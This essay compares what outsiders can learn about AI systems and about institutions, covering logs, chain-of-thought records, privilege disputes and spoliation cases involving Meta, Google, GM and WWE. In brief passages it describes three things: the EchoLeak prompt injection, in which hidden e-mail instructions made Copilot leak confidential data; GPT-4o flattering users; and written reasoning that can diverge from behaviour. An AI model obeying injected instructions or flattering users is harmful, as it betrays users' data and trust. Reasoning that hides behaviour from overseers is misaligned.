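# Documents and Witnesses, Weights and Activations: How Transparent Institutions and AI Systems Are to Outsiders

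## What an outsider needs in order to know what a system did

Companies, government agencies and courts make decisions that affect outsiders, and AI systems now make or shape many similar decisions. When an institution or AI system does harm, the people affected usually have to work out afterwards what happened and why. They rely on documents and the people who were there to understand what an institution did. For an AI system, they use logs from when it ran, its answers to questions, and sometimes its weights and activations.

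In a hypothetical case, a health insurer stops paying for an elderly patient's stay in a rehabilitation clinic, and she goes home too early and is badly hurt in a fall. In one version, a committee of five employees made the decision in a half-hour meeting. In the other, an AI agent made it. The agent is a language model connected to the insurer's databases and email, and it reads a file and acts on it without a person approving each step.

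| | Committee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What went in | Case summary, policy manual, e-mails from managers | Standing instructions from the developer, the patient's file, pages retrieved from databases |
| Deliberation | Whatever the minute-taker wrote down | The model's written reasoning, if the company keeps it |
| What came out | A vote and a letter | Messages, commands to other software, a letter |
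| Circumstances | Calendar entries, attendance list | Times, model version, settings, error messages |
| What remains | Five people with memories | The same model, open to questions, inspection or a second run |

The records in both columns may be less complete than they seem. *Managing Opacity* (Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi, 2016), a paper on organizational communication, points out that if somebody deliberately kept an expected member out of a meeting and the minutes do not mention it, nobody can later establish it from the minutes. Software logs are more literal, but they also have gaps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that operates a web browser. Its log consists of page snapshots, which may not show whether the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

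An investigator can run the agent again if the company has kept the same model version, the complete inputs and the settings, and if the databases the agent consulted have not changed. The investigator cannot do the same with the committee, because its members already know the outcome.

### The terms

Legibility is the extent to which someone outside a system can find out what it did and why. The term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), where it describes nearly the opposite relation, a state's ability to see its own population. Premodern states knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land or even identity. Permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land surveys helped officials learn these things, which made it easier to tax and conscript people. Here, the term describes what a citizen or her lawyer can learn about a system.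 Scott's state could force a population into forms that were easy to read, but an outsider can seldom do that to a company. Scott also compares official records to abridged maps, because they show only the activity that interested the official. An insurer's files are similarly limited to what the insurer recorded for its own purposes.

An outsider is anyone who does not run the system, and outsiders differ a good deal in what they can demand. A litigant can use a court's powers, and a regulator can use whatever inspection powers a statute grants. An independent auditor sees what the contract allows. Journalists depend on published material and on people willing to talk, and members of the public depend mostly on what the company chooses to publish. A company's regulator can therefore learn a lot about it while its customers learn very little.

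A litigant's main tool, especially in the United States, is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. Exceptions include attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. In a deposition, a witness answers questions under oath before trial, and a court reporter or a recording captures every word.

The basic record of what an AI system did is the log, which software writes automatically while the system runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, includes in the log the instructions and messages that go into a model, everything the model writes, the replies from the tools it uses, and metadata such as times and error codes. The transcript is the readable part of the log, which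 shows what people and other software told the model, what it wrote and what it did.

A transcript may contain a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Investigators value it because it often shows intent before any action does, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes. But the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

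A language model converts its input into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce the next piece of text. Weights are the numbers that determine how the model does this. They are fixed after training, so they are the same for every patient's file. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input. Such a system would normally discard the activations for the injured patient's file immediately. Interpretability research tries to work out from weights and activations what a model represents and why it acts as it does. Investigators have nothing comparable for a committee, only the memories of its members, who have interests of their own.

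### Five conditions and their product

For an outsider to learn the truth about the insurer's decision, five things have to go right.

1. A record or a witness exists. Laws that require public boards to meet in the open sometimes fail here: members settle the matter in an unofficial closed meeting, and the official record shows their votes and little else.
2. It survives until somebody asks. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues. A family might take longer than that to find a lawyer.
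3. The outsider can reach it, by consent, by law or through a leak.
4. The outsider can find the relevant part. In the early 1970s the library of the London School of Economics had a third catalogue that simply listed books in the order in which they had arrived. The books were on the shelves, and hardly anyone could find them.
5. The outsider understands it correctly. Governments change the definitions behind their statistics, and a reader who does not know the dates of the changes will misread the series.

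The examples of the board meetings, the library and the statistics come from Stohl and colleagues, whose scheme is a close precedent for the five conditions. They call information about an organization visible when somebody has recorded and stored it, somebody has approved its release, and outsiders can get at it, which includes knowing that it exists and having the skill to interpret it. They argue that outsiders cannot reconstruct the decision if any of these is missing. The five conditions divide these three requirements more finely and allow for witnesses as well as records.

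Each condition presupposes the ones before it, so the chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities. With E for existence, S for survival, R for reaching, F for finding and U for understanding:

P(truth) = P(E) × P(S | E) × P(R | E, S) × P(F | E, S, R) × P(U | E, S, R, F)

The upright bar means "given that", so P(S | E) is the probability that a record survives, given that it existed. This is the chain rule of probability, which does not assume that the steps are independent.

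Invented numbers show how the product behaves. If each of the five steps succeeds with probability 0.8, the outsider succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If the probability of the third step, reaching the record, falls to 0.05 while the others stay at 0.8, the result drops to about 0.02. Making the other four steps perfect raises it only to 0.05, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. On this measure, an AI system with flawless logs that no outsider can obtain is about as legible as a committee that kept no minutes and whose members will not talk.

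The formula describes one route to the truth, and there may be several. A witness can make up for a shredded memo. If two independent routes each succeed with probability 0.33, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67², or about 0.55. But the routes are unlikely to be independent when the same legal department controls the memo, the witness and the log.

Within a route, making one step easier can also make another harder. Stohl and colleagues argue that releasing more information sometimes makes an organization harder to understand, because the important item gets lost in the rest, either by accident or because somebody released the rest to hide it. In such cases, a larger disclosure improves the odds at the third step but worsens them at the fourth.

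An outsider who fails at the fifth step, by misreading a document or believing a false explanation, has a wrong answer and no reason to keep looking, whereas one who cannot get the document generally knows that something is missing.

### Secrecy by choice and opacity that remains

An outsider may be kept ignorant because someone, such as an insurer, chose to withhold a document. But a document can also be disclosed and still explain nothing, and then there may be no one to blame. In a 2016 paper on machine learning that later writers on the subject often cite, Jenna Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity. The first is deliberate concealment. The second is technical illiteracy, where the system makes sense only to people with specialist training. The third is intrinsic to how machine-learning systems work and can prevent even specialists from understanding them.

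A court order can force disclosure, and an expert witness can explain what outsiders lack the training to understand, but neither helps if nobody has the explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused its GPT-4o model to flatter users. Although the company had complete access to the system, Ezell and colleagues recount that it could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

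In *Deep opacity in AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks knowledge. Opacity is shallow when the person affected does not know how a system reached its result but the institution could find out, as when a bank tells an applicant only that the system declined her. It is standard, or "black box", when the experts do not know either, and Müller puts neural networks here. It is deep when nobody can know in advance everything that a body of data might reveal, since a future method, or a combination with other data, may extract what today's methods cannot. Müller worries about the effect on privacy, but deep opacity is also mildly good news for an investigator, because a log that explains little this year may explain more later.

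In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), the Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone considers deliberate secrecy the most consequential of these kinds. His example is nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The news outlet STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the system went live. According to the lawsuit that followed, about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. For years the company fought to limit what it had to disclose. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on how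 its internal AI review board works, but did not ask it to publish source code.

Outsiders can use denial rates and appeal results to show that a system probably denies care too often, without understanding the model. Patients who appeal may well have stronger cases than other patients, so the nine-in-ten figure does not carry over to all denials. It is harder to explain why the system denied care to a particular patient, and Cofone grants that engineers often cannot say exactly why a specific input produced a specific output. His "usually" therefore depends on what the outsider wants to know. Ordinary disclosure can give a regulator much of what it needs to find a pattern, but it may not be enough for a family suing over a single fall.

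Committees are intrinsically opaque too, since members may not know why they voted as they did. Müller remarks that humans are not very good at explaining their decisions either. People ordinarily ask each other for some justification, and for more as the stakes rise.

### Corporations, AI systems and the companies in between

People were comparing corporations with AI before today's agents existed. In December 2017 the science-fiction novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs" in a talk in Leipzig (Boing Boing, 2017). The same month, MetaFilter readers discussed an essay by Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, in the forum thread *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017). Chiang argued that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with unrestrained capitalism.

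Both men were writing about goals. The philosopher Christian List (2021) developed the parallel more carefully in *Group agency and artificial intelligence*. He argues that corporations, courts and states can act as goal-directed agents over and above their members, and that AI systems are also non-human agents, so the two raise similar questions about who bears responsibility. Transparency came up at *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a July 2025 workshop at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, whose organizers asked whether work on corporate transparency might bear on the kind of explainability people should want from AI.

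Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* lists many limits to the parallel. Most concern power, such as the fact that a corporation thinks no faster than its employees. The limit relevant to legibility is that the people in a corporation have their own interests, and an executive may put avoiding personal liability ahead of the firm's profit. This divided loyalty also produces witnesses and whistleblowers. A model has no employees who might resign and talk, although the company that runs it does.

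Outsiders nearly always see an AI system through the company that develops or deploys it. These companies hold the complete logs, the chains of thought and the system documentation, while public databases of AI incidents draw on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an e-mail with hidden instructions. Public advisories described what happened but left out the details that would show how and why the model complied. Scott describes states in a similar position. Where a society was opaque to them, they depended on local guides who knew it well and were likely to put their own interests first. The critical essay *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* calls the leading AI companies "dark grey boxes" that are closed about both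 their models and their own decision-making.

How legible an AI system is to outsiders therefore depends partly on how legible its operator is. A firm practised at withholding e-mails can withhold logs with the same lawyers and on the same grounds, so the third factor in the product depends largely on the firm. This dependence can also help the outsider. In the nH Predict case, managers set the 1% target, and inspecting the model would not have revealed it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, only partly reduce the dependence. An outsider can study the weights, but the insurer still holds the log of what the model did with a particular patient's file.

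## How organizations avoid leaving plain records

The insurer's committee could have decided the patient's case by phone without taking minutes, leaving no record. It could have kept minutes that avoid every word a jury might dislike, which would make them harder to understand. Or its members could have copied a lawyer on their e-mails and later withheld the whole exchange as legal advice. Each of these practices has legitimate uses, and none involves destroying an existing record, which the law treats more severely.

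### Calls instead of e-mails

An employee who notices a problem asks a colleague to call instead of describing it in an e-mail. They hold a meeting where nobody takes notes, then pass on the decision by word of mouth. If somebody sues three years later, the only record is a calendar entry. The outsider has to question the participants, who may have left the company and can often truthfully say they do not remember. American companies must keep relevant documents once they expect a lawsuit, but outside certain regulated fields they generally have no duty to write their discussions down.

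General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. The company then hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why. In his 2014 report, employees said they had taken no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Although the company cooperated and he interviewed more than 200 people, Valukas found it nearly impossible to establish who had made particular decisions.

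Some lawyers openly recommend leaving fewer written records. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the two business associations filed in support of Meta, quotes a business law handbook that advises counsel to tell managers "to stop writing memos or correspondence regarding the dispute". The associations' reason is that an opponent can obtain a memo by a single employee even if it never reflected the company's final position. Keeping no records also hurts the company, since colleagues who missed a meeting have no notes to consult. Companies are therefore likely to avoid writing only about matters they expect to fight over, which are the ones outsiders most want to know about.

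### Wording for a future court

In May 2014 the US road-safety regulator published a General Motors training presentation from 2008 that listed 69 words and phrases for employees to avoid. The list included "defect" and "safety" as well as more colourful terms such as "deathtrap" and "Kevorkianesque". Employees were to write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". An investigator who searches such a company's files for "defect" will miss reports written this way, and one who finds them may not realize how serious the problem was.

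Google's training programme, Communicate with Care, taught employees to avoid terms that matter in antitrust law, such as "market share" and "dominance". Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, wrote that he was "taken aback" by the company's efforts to avoid a paper trail. He imposed no sanctions, because they would not have changed his finding on liability.

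Some of this can reasonably be defended. The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice point out that an engineer who writes "this is negligence" is drawing a legal conclusion, and that a hostile lawyer can present one person's speculation as the company's knowledge. A lawyer who replaces "negligence" with the measured failure rate improves the document for everyone, including a future court. Such an edit is harder to defend when it makes the document less informative.

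### How privilege works

A company may be able to withhold even a plainly written record under attorney-client privilege. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in October 2025 in a consumer-protection suit against Meta, sets out the usual elements. The client must be seeking legal advice from a lawyer who is acting as a lawyer. The communication must relate to that purpose, and the client must have made it in confidence and not waived the protection. The party claiming the privilege must prove that it applies.

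In *Upjohn* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover messages from a corporation's ordinary employees to its lawyers. The privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it, so an engineer who told the company's lawyer about a cracked part must still answer questions about the crack.

Many messages to lawyers mix legal and commercial matters. Federal courts in California decide whether such a message is privileged by asking which purpose was primary, even if the message is labeled "privileged". Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits in Oakland over social media's effects on young people, applied this test in August 2026. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she considers a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice, even when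 they concern risk. At the same hearing, she upheld Meta's privilege claim over an exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion.

Companies have claimed attorney-client privilege to keep records from outsiders. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told Judge Mehta that Google had trained employees to add a lawyer to sensitive e-mails, mark them as privileged and ask for advice. According to the department, the lawyers often never replied. Tobacco companies went further and had lawyers select and supervise scientific research on smoking so that they could claim privilege over the results. In 1998 a Minnesota court ordered the industry to release about 39,000 documents that it had withheld as privileged.

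### How false claims get through

Courts have several ways to check a claim of privilege, and each has a weak point.

1. **The company sorts its own documents.** Its reviewers have good reason to withhold when in doubt. Steptoe's *Check Your Parachute* describes a company, Arena, that handed over more than 22,000 documents, of which over 5,400 were privileged. In August 2026 a judge in New York held that Arena had lost the privilege for all of them. Wrongly withholding a document often costs a company nothing worse than having to produce it later.
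2. **The company lists what it withheld in a privilege log.** The log must describe each document well enough for the opponent to assess the claim without revealing the protected content. The company writes these descriptions itself, so a business discussion described as "request for legal advice" looks like the real thing.
3. **A judge reads disputed documents in private, or "in camera".** Judges have time for only a few. In a suit involving the Estuary Transit District, the *Order on Motion to Compel* (2026) upheld the privilege for seven documents that the judge had read. The plaintiffs had challenged another 113, and the judge sent those back for a senior member of the withholding side's own legal team to check.
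4. **A special master reviews the claims.** This is an outside expert, often a retired judge, whom the court appoints when there are too many documents for the judge. A special master may also have to rely on samples.
5. **The court applies the crime-fraud exception.** Privilege does not protect communications in which a client seeks a lawyer's help with a crime or fraud. Some courts extend the exception to other serious misconduct, including the destruction of evidence.

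An opponent who invokes the crime-fraud exception needs some idea of what a document contains before having the right to read it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the threshold for a private reading by the judge "relatively low" in its *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge*, issued in a copyright suit by authors against Meta. But the plaintiffs still need facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the document may support their claim. In the D.C. case, the government's lawyers had such facts because Meta had produced the four disputed documents and then clawed them back, or demanded their return as privileged. The lawyers argued partly from their memory of the documents. Had Meta withheld them from the start, the lawyers would have had only the log, which the court considered insufficient.

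### Meta's teen-safety presentation

One of those four documents was a chat from July 2023. Employees at Instagram, which Meta owns, were preparing slides about teenagers' exposure to harmful content for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reported the chat's contents after lawyers for 29 states showed it to a jury on 25 August 2026. One company lawyer started editing the slides, and at least five more joined in. They removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate. The slides had described teenagers and parents as "worried about social media", but the new version said they "care deeply" about it.

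One employee guessed in the chat that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. She later passed on a lawyer's instruction that the slides should create no "litigation exposure risk" for Mosseri or Eulenstein.

Mosseri testified that he had known nothing about this and had never encouraged people to bring him less information. He described legal review as a way to get expert input on complicated issues. According to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), he also objected to lawyers and reporters picking small pieces out of much longer documents. Francesco Fogu, a director of product design who took part in the chat, testified that his team moved data from the beginning of the slides to a later part. He added that the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024.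 If Fogu is right about the slides, the lawyers changed the presentation's emphasis more than its content. Comparing the successive versions could show whether he is right.

Four courts considered whether outsiders could read the chat, and they disagreed about both the result and the reasons.

| Court | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. Superior Court, October 2025 | Meta must produce it | Probable cause that Meta used legal advice to obscure its liability |
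| Federal magistrate judge Peter Kang, 2026 | The lawyers' advice stays secret, but Meta must produce earlier versions of the slides | Nobody destroyed evidence, because the earlier versions survive |
| Los Angeles County Superior Court, January 2026 | The advice stays secret | No showing that Meta destroyed or concealed evidence |
| Chief Judge Gonzalez Rogers, August 2026 | The jury may see it | The lawyers gave business advice, which is not privileged |

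The D.C. court found only probable cause and did not decide whether Meta had committed a fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reports that Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and denied that anyone had deleted research findings. In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to intervene, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). That is a weaker finding than agreeing with the lower court.

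Judge Kang's ruling depended on the version history. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning that the plaintiffs could discover every change by comparing the texts before and after the lawyers' advice. Meta had kept the earlier slides but had not handed them over, and Kang left the plaintiffs free to try again if those versions did not exist. His approach protects the lawyers' advice and still recovers the original document, but only if the company's software saved each draft.

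The states obtained the full chat on the day they questioned Mosseri about it, three years after the employees wrote it. They announced a settlement with Meta the next day.

### The 93% figure

Families and school districts have their own claims against Meta before Gonzalez Rogers, and their complaint about privilege concerns far more than one chat. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 they and the states objected that Meta had produced more than 73,841 documents it had previously listed as privileged, months after the deadline for gathering evidence. Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* describes a later hearing at which plaintiffs' lawyers alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand for attorney-client privilege in logs of withheld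 documents. The hats suggest that claiming privilege was routine enough to joke about, but they don't prove that any particular claim was false. The judge ordered Meta to re-examine 300 documents.

In October, Meta agreed to a much larger review under Suzanne Segal, a retired magistrate judge serving as special master. Lozano (2026), in *Meta Accused of Hiding Evidence in Teen Addiction Lawsuits, Faces Sanctions*, reports that Meta must re-examine an average of at least 20,000 documents a week and finish by 30 December. Segal checks samples of the documents Meta still wants to withhold, and the plaintiffs say she has found more that Meta should release.

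On 13 November 2026 the plaintiffs told the court that Meta had reversed its decisions to withhold or redact documents in about 93% of the cases reviewed so far. The figure comes from a party seeking sanctions, and the documents reviewed early may differ from the rest. A company facing a tight deadline and an angry judge may also give up claims it could have defended. But even if only half of the reversals involved invalid claims, Meta would have wrongly withheld or redacted nearly half of the documents reviewed.

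Meta says its lawyers acted in good faith, and a spokesperson called the request for sanctions a litigation tactic. Gonzalez Rogers has ruled against Meta on individual documents. According to Law360's *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction* case page, she also called one of its in-house lawyers "absolutely wrong" about the legal standard. She has not decided whether Meta abused the privilege as a general practice, and will hear arguments on sanctions on 14 December. The plaintiffs want her to tell jurors about the withholding, stop Meta from reclaiming the new documents and make it pay their legal fees.

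The documents arrived more than 18 months after the original deadlines and about three months before a trial set for February 2027. By then, the plaintiffs had questioned witnesses without them. A company can therefore gain much of the advantage of a false privilege claim even if it eventually abandons the claim.

### What confidentiality protects

The main argument for privilege is that people will not tell their lawyers the truth if an opponent can read it later. A manager who suspects that a product breaks the law should be able to ask a lawyer, and the lawyer should be able to say plainly if it does. The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice stress that companies also need to know in advance which conversations are privileged. They quote the Supreme Court's remark in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all". They add that plaintiffs usually have few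 documents of their own to search, so lengthy disputes over privilege can push a company to settle weak claims.

If the argument is right, abolishing privilege would give outsiders less than they might hope, because many of the frank messages would never be written. The argument gives much less support to privilege over research that a company would have done anyway. Gonzalez Rogers suggested a way to separate the messages from the research. If a lawyer tells a researcher to change report A, and the company publishes a revised version, A1, the lawyer's message can stay secret while the researcher testifies about what A contained. Records of who opened and edited a file can also help. Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits* reports that a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over such records for dozens of trial exhibits.

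### How the Federal Reserve changed when it learned of its transcripts

It is hard to test whether people speak less freely when they expect disclosure, because unrecorded conversations leave nothing to compare. The US Federal Reserve is a rare exception. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. The staff also kept typed transcripts, although most members believed that no other record survived once the minutes were finished. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged the transcripts to Congress, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers can now compare what members said before and after they knew the public would read it.

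In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage coded whether each participant in meetings from 1989 to 1997 voiced disagreement with Greenspan's policy proposal. Participants voiced disagreement less often after 1993. Formal votes would have been a poor measure, because members often objected in discussion and then voted with the chairman. In an earlier paper on the same period, Meade estimated that members disagreed about 30% of the time in discussion, but less than 10% of the time in official votes. Comparing meetings before and after 1993 cannot rule out other causes, however. The economy was steadier in the mid-1990s and Greenspan's reputation was growing, and either could have made disagreement rarer.

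Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat tried to deal with this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used the transcripts of 149 meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006, and had an algorithm sort the language into 40 topics. They then compared how newer and longer-serving members changed after 1993. Publication should affect newer members more because they still have reputations to build, whereas a steadier economy should affect everyone.

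When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures than before, which suggests they prepared more thoroughly. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they spoke less, asked fewer questions and stayed closer to Greenspan's topics. The three economists also measured members' influence by how much others later took up their topics. Newer members became more influential by this measure, so the better preparation may have outweighed the added conformity. The method assumes that nothing else around 1993 affected newer members differently from longer-serving ones.

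These results give some support to both sides of the argument over privilege, since expecting an audience made people more careful with facts but less willing to disagree. Developers of AI systems face a related problem, because training that penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning can change the writing without changing the behaviour. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee could not switch off the tape recorder, but an Instagram employee who fears disclosure can phone a colleague instead of writing. In a company, more disclosure may therefore lead to fewer records instead of better-prepared ones.

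Delaying a record's release is one way to protect candour without losing it. US freedom-of-information law lets federal agencies withhold many internal deliberations, but only for 25 years. Historians can wait that long, but the family of a patient hurt in a fall usually has only a few years to sue.

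## How records are destroyed and what courts do about it

Companies delete e-mails and chats every day to save storage, to protect privacy and often to leave less for an opponent in a future lawsuit to read. Most of this is lawful. Deletion becomes spoliation when someone destroys, alters or fails to keep evidence that they had a legal duty to preserve. An American civil court's response depends mainly on when that duty began and what the person who deleted the evidence intended.

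### When the duty to preserve begins

A party must start keeping relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, or reasonably should. The health insurer could normally delete the committee's e-mails about the elderly patient on its usual schedule, but it would have to stop once her family's lawyer wrote to threaten a claim, if not sooner. A court can also order a party to preserve records, as one did in 2025 for ChatGPT conversations.

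The company's lawyers then send a litigation hold, a notice that tells employees to keep anything relevant and to switch off automatic deletion. The duty to keep records can begin before the notice goes out. In *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation* (2026), shareholders alleged that Vince McMahon, who controlled WWE, had steered its sale to a friend's company. In June 2022, WWE had sent a hold about sexual misconduct allegations against McMahon, and in January 2023 it sent another about the possible sale. The executives argued that they had no duty to keep messages about the sale until the second notice. The Delaware judge, J. Travis Laster, ruled that the duty had begun by 31 August 2022, because mergers lead to lawsuits so often that experienced executives expect them.

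A hold also fails if nobody turns off automatic deletion. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, keeps messages indefinitely by default, but any participant in a chat can set a timer that deletes everyone's copies. On 5 August 2022, the day the US Department of Justice asked WWE for information about the allegations, its co-chief executive Nick Khan set his chat with McMahon to delete messages after one hour. The hold he had received six weeks earlier made recipients responsible for stopping automatic deletion themselves.

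### How anyone notices

An opponent who has never seen a record has to infer that it once existed, sometimes from a conversation that breaks off at an interesting point. In 2023 Khan texted McMahon the single word "Langis". Bloomberg Law's *McMahon, WWE Sanctioned Over Deleted Texts* (2026) explains that this is "Signal" spelled backwards and that McMahon did not understand it. Laster read it as a suggestion to continue the conversation on Signal.

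Metadata can survive after messages are deleted. After federal agents returned the phone and tablet they had seized from McMahon, his lawyers had the devices analysed. The analysis recovered no messages, but it showed who had taken part in each Signal chat and when somebody had changed the disappearing-message timer. The shareholders could then compare those changes with the dates of the merger talks. Bloomberg Government's *McMahon, WWE Leaders' Signal Use in UFC Deal Probed by Investors* (2026) reports that McMahon's lawyers denied there was a gap, since they had handed over 22,000 messages. That number is weak evidence, because people who move their sensitive conversations to another app can still have thousands of ordinary messages to hand over.

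Other people's copies are often the best source, but an outsider cannot count on them. In *FTC v. Noland* (2021), a consumer-protection case, the main defendant used an encrypted e-mail account to send witnesses something close to a script for their statements. The Federal Trade Commission learned of this only because one recipient anonymously passed the e-mails on. The defendants also coordinated to delete Signal from their phones just before handing the phones over for copying, and neither side's specialists could recover the messages.

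### Arthur Andersen and the law passed after Enron

In October 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen expected the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate its client Enron, an energy company close to collapse. One of Andersen's lawyers reminded the Enron team of the firm's document retention policy, which also covered what to throw away. On 23 October the partner in charge told staff to follow the policy, and according to a later indictment they shredded tons of paper. An assistant told them to stop on 9 November, the day after the SEC served a subpoena.

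A jury convicted Andersen in 2002, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). The statute made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade other people to destroy documents needed in an official proceeding. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if the firm sincerely believed its conduct was lawful, and had not required them to link the shredding to any particular proceeding the firm had in mind. The Supreme Court faulted both instructions. It accepted that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, but it did not hold that the shredding was innocent. By then, Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all of its 28,000 American employees.

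Congress had already responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under one of its provisions, 18 USC 1519, anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. This applies to the employee who shreds the record as well as the manager who gave the order, even if the investigation has not yet begun. The provision does not cover ordinary private lawsuits. An insurance employee who deleted e-mails only to defeat the family's claim would mainly risk penalties under state law or from the civil court hearing the case.

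### The tests in Rule 37(e)

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records in federal civil cases. A judge applies its tests in roughly this order.

1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the information when it disappeared?
2. Did it disappear because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it?
3. Is it beyond recovery? If a colleague's copy turns up, the rule provides no sanction.
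4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear about the deletion.
5. Did the party act with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information? Only then may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party.

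Measures under the fourth test are supposed to put the opponent roughly where it would have been if the records had survived. Measures under the fifth can decide the case, and a court that finds intent doesn't need separate proof of harm.

The intent requirement dates from 2015. *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, recounts that several federal appeals courts had until then allowed an unfavourable inference when a party was merely negligent. The change covers only electronic records, so in those courts a company can still face a harsher penalty for carelessly losing a paper memo than for carelessly losing the same text as an e-mail. Delaware's state rule is also stricter than the federal one, since it permits the presumption when a party acted recklessly.

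People seldom admit that they deleted something to hide it, so judges infer intent from circumstances. The federal appeals court for the western states has listed the timing of the deletion, taking active steps to delete, and keeping some records but not others as evidence of intent, according to LCW's *Case Dismissed After Circumstantial Evidence Showed That Employee Deleted Relevant Texts*.

### Google's chats before three judges

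For years, Google's internal chat software deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. Google sent litigation holds but left this default in place, so each employee had to decide which conversations to save. Google changed the setting for employees under a hold in February 2023, after its opponents complained in court.

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store. In March 2023 the judge, James Donato, found that Google had intended to subvert discovery. He later told the jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google. In December they found for Epic on every claim, but they did not have to explain how much the chats mattered.

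The Justice Department complained about the same deletions in its two antitrust cases, which judges decided without a jury. In the search case, Judge Mehta imposed no sanctions but warned that a company that leaves preservation to its employees "does so at its own peril". In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote in April 2025 that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions, but she imposed none because the surviving evidence was enough to rule against Google on most of the claims. An adverse inference matters only in a close case, so a company that loses on its remaining documents may face no extra penalty for destroying the others.

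### Rulings in 2026

Judges decided several disputes over missing records in 2026, and the outcomes varied with what they could find about the deleter's state of mind.

| Case | What disappeared | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions and others v. Trump administration | Signal chats about staff cuts | Intent to deprive | Court presumes the chats were unfavourable |
| Forrest v. Meta | Data on scam ads as users saw them | Gross negligence | Limits on Meta's arguments, a jury instruction, legal fees |
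| WWE shareholders v. McMahon and others | Signal chats during a merger | At least recklessness | Court presumes certain facts |
| WP Engine v. Automattic | Allegedly, messages on three apps | None by mid-October | Judge leaned toward no sanctions |

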